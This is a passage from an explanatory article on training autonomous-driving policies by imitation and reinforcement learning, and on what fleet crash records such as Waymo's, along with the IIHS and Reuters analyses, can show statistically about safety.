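| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 55% less often than cloning. A method that imitates while practicing in simulation, with no explicit penalty for collisions, achieved about half of that improvement. Across all segments, it did slightly better than the combined method. The combined method also covered less distance, which may have made it easier to avoid collisions. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making safety much worse.

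Choosing which situations to train on also helped plain clones, and it did not require ranking any drivers. A clone trained on all 6.4 million segments failed on 9.74% of the hardest ones, while a clone trained on 400,000 difficult segments failed on 5.79%. Training on only the 40,000 hardest raised the failure rate to 7.66%, because too little data remained.

Nuro, another self-driving company, keeps imitation and safety more separate. In its method, *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), a model trained by imitation proposes several paths. Two other models estimate how much progress each path would make and how risky it is. If any paths fall below a risk limit, the system favors the one among them that would make the most progress. Otherwise it takes the least risky path. The demonstrations still limit what the system can do, because it can't choose a safe maneuver that the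 imitation model didn't propose.

Shang and colleagues also score candidate paths, using a simulator:

score = no at-fault collision × on drivable road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12.

The first two terms multiply the rest, so a path that scores zero on either gets zero overall, however comfortable it is. The model then learns to prefer a safe path to one that looks like the human's but scores badly. It averaged 90.0 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for the best earlier imitation method and 94.8 for human drivers.

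Newer systems follow the same pattern. *Apollo World* (2026) adds reinforcement learning because its earlier training didn't directly penalize collisions, but it keeps an imitation term so that the model stays close to recorded driving. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) instead corrects the paths a finished model proposes. The next table compares collision rates with and without the added safety method.

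| Work | Test | Imitation-trained model | With added safety method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booher and colleagues | Public simulator, share of scenes with a collision | 41.3% | 16.8% | −59% |
| Booher and colleagues | Nuro's own difficult scenes, clone set to 100 | 100 | 82 | −18% |
| *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* | Simulated routes, collisions per kilometer | 8.19 | 5.62 | −31% |

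These rates are useful only for comparing methods, since no human driver has eight collisions per kilometer. In both of Nuro's tests, and in Lu and colleagues' work, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and didn't react to the car being tested. Of 40 sampled failures of Lu and colleagues' combined policy, 15 happened because a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car had left its recorded path.

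Some of the gains came with worse results on other measures. In the public simulator, the car left the road in 22% of scenes with Nuro's method, up from 14%. On the company's own scenes, adding paths from hand-written rules made the car much less likely to get stuck but undid about a third of the reduction in collisions.

Unlike road records, simulation lets developers see a policy fail thousands of times without hurting anyone and trace each failure to the actions that led to it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains its driving model in a simulator and uses a "Critic" to evaluate the driving. With such a system, a developer relies less on demonstrators to teach the model to avoid collisions, but still needs them to teach ordinary driving.

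### What a fleet's record can establish

A person's crash record is weak evidence of how safely they drive, because nobody drives far enough. The miles driven by a fleet of cars running the same software effectively form one driver's record. According to Waymo, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. An average American would need almost 20,000 years to drive that far.

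Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human rate as exact and assume Waymo's crashes follow a Poisson distribution.

| Severity | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
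|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The injury result doesn't depend much on how Waymo adjusted the data. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that correction, the reduction would still be 74%. The count of serious crashes leaves out cases for which Waymo couldn't get a police report in time. If the true count were six instead of three, the reduction would still be 90%.

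A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles. Their overall crash rate was 68% lower, though it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate of 0.017 drivers in fatal crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had between four and five such crashes over Waymo's distance. If none of Waymo's crashes had been fatal, the rule of three would put its rate at no more than about two-thirds of the national average. If all three serious crashes had been fatal, the record would be consistent with average human driving, which would produce three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance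 a third of the time. The national rate is only a rough standard for city streets because it also includes rural roads and freeways.

If the fleet's true fatal crash rate is a fifth of the national average, Waymo would typically need about 1.2 billion miles of driving to show that the rate is below half the average. Quartz (2026) reported that the fleet had passed 220 million miles by March, so it drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, reaching 1.2 billion would take over four more years.

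Waymo's software also changes, so the total combines the records of several versions. A new version that drove for three months at the mid-2026 pace would have about 34 injury crashes if it matched the fleet's average and about 67 if it were twice as dangerous, a difference Waymo could detect. But the expected number of serious crashes would rise only from about 0.5 to 1.1, an increase that could easily go unnoticed.

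Tesla has far more cars on the road, but people supervise most of them, so their crash records reflect the driver and the software together. Drivers can also switch the software off when traffic gets difficult. Reuters found that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with a national rate that included less severe crashes in which a vehicle was towed. This made cars using its driver-assistance systems appear to go ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. An analysis for Reuters that counted only airbag crashes on both sides reduced the figure to about three times. Even that analysis compared Teslas averaging 4 years old with a national fleet averaging 13, and newer cars of all brands have more safety features. A large number of miles doesn't correct for differences like these.

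### Copying an automated driver

Judging by its crash record, Waymo's system would be a much safer demonstrator than an average driver with a clean record. California drivers with three clean years had 7% fewer later accidents than average, while Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The gap would be smaller if a company recruited sober, attentive people with modern cars. Waymo notes that a crash rate for unimpaired drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has good figures for how far they drive.

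A clone might not inherit the whole advantage, because some of it probably comes from what the car can sense. *LEAD* shows how much this can matter in simulation. Its clone more than doubled the best previous scores on two benchmarks after the researchers limited what the automated expert could see and gave the clone better route information. A company whose cars have only cameras would face a similar problem if it copied a car that also has lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

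The road record also reflects the complete system, not just the driving model. Gravell writes in *Waymo AI* that a separate safety check reviews the model's decisions before the car acts on them. A developer should therefore copy what the cars did rather than what the model proposed, or include a similar check in the new system. Gravell also explains that Waymo trains the smaller models in its cars to imitate larger ones, so it already uses automated demonstrators.

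A fleet's record covers only the conditions in which it drove. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the comparison covers cities with little snow. Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Its injury crashes at intersections were 96% less common than human drivers', but its front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% less common. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment and human drivers would have had 13, a difference too small to rule out chance.

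Recordings from a single demonstrator also all contain the same faults. These faults can't average out as individual drivers' oddities do, so a clone would learn them as normal driving. Developers could look for them in the fleet's near misses and minor collisions, which are far more common than serious crashes.

The clone would still need its own safety record, because copying errors could make it less safe than the original. By the rule of three, it would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its injury crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers in Waymo's cities. To show the same for serious crashes, it would have to drive about 14 million miles without one.
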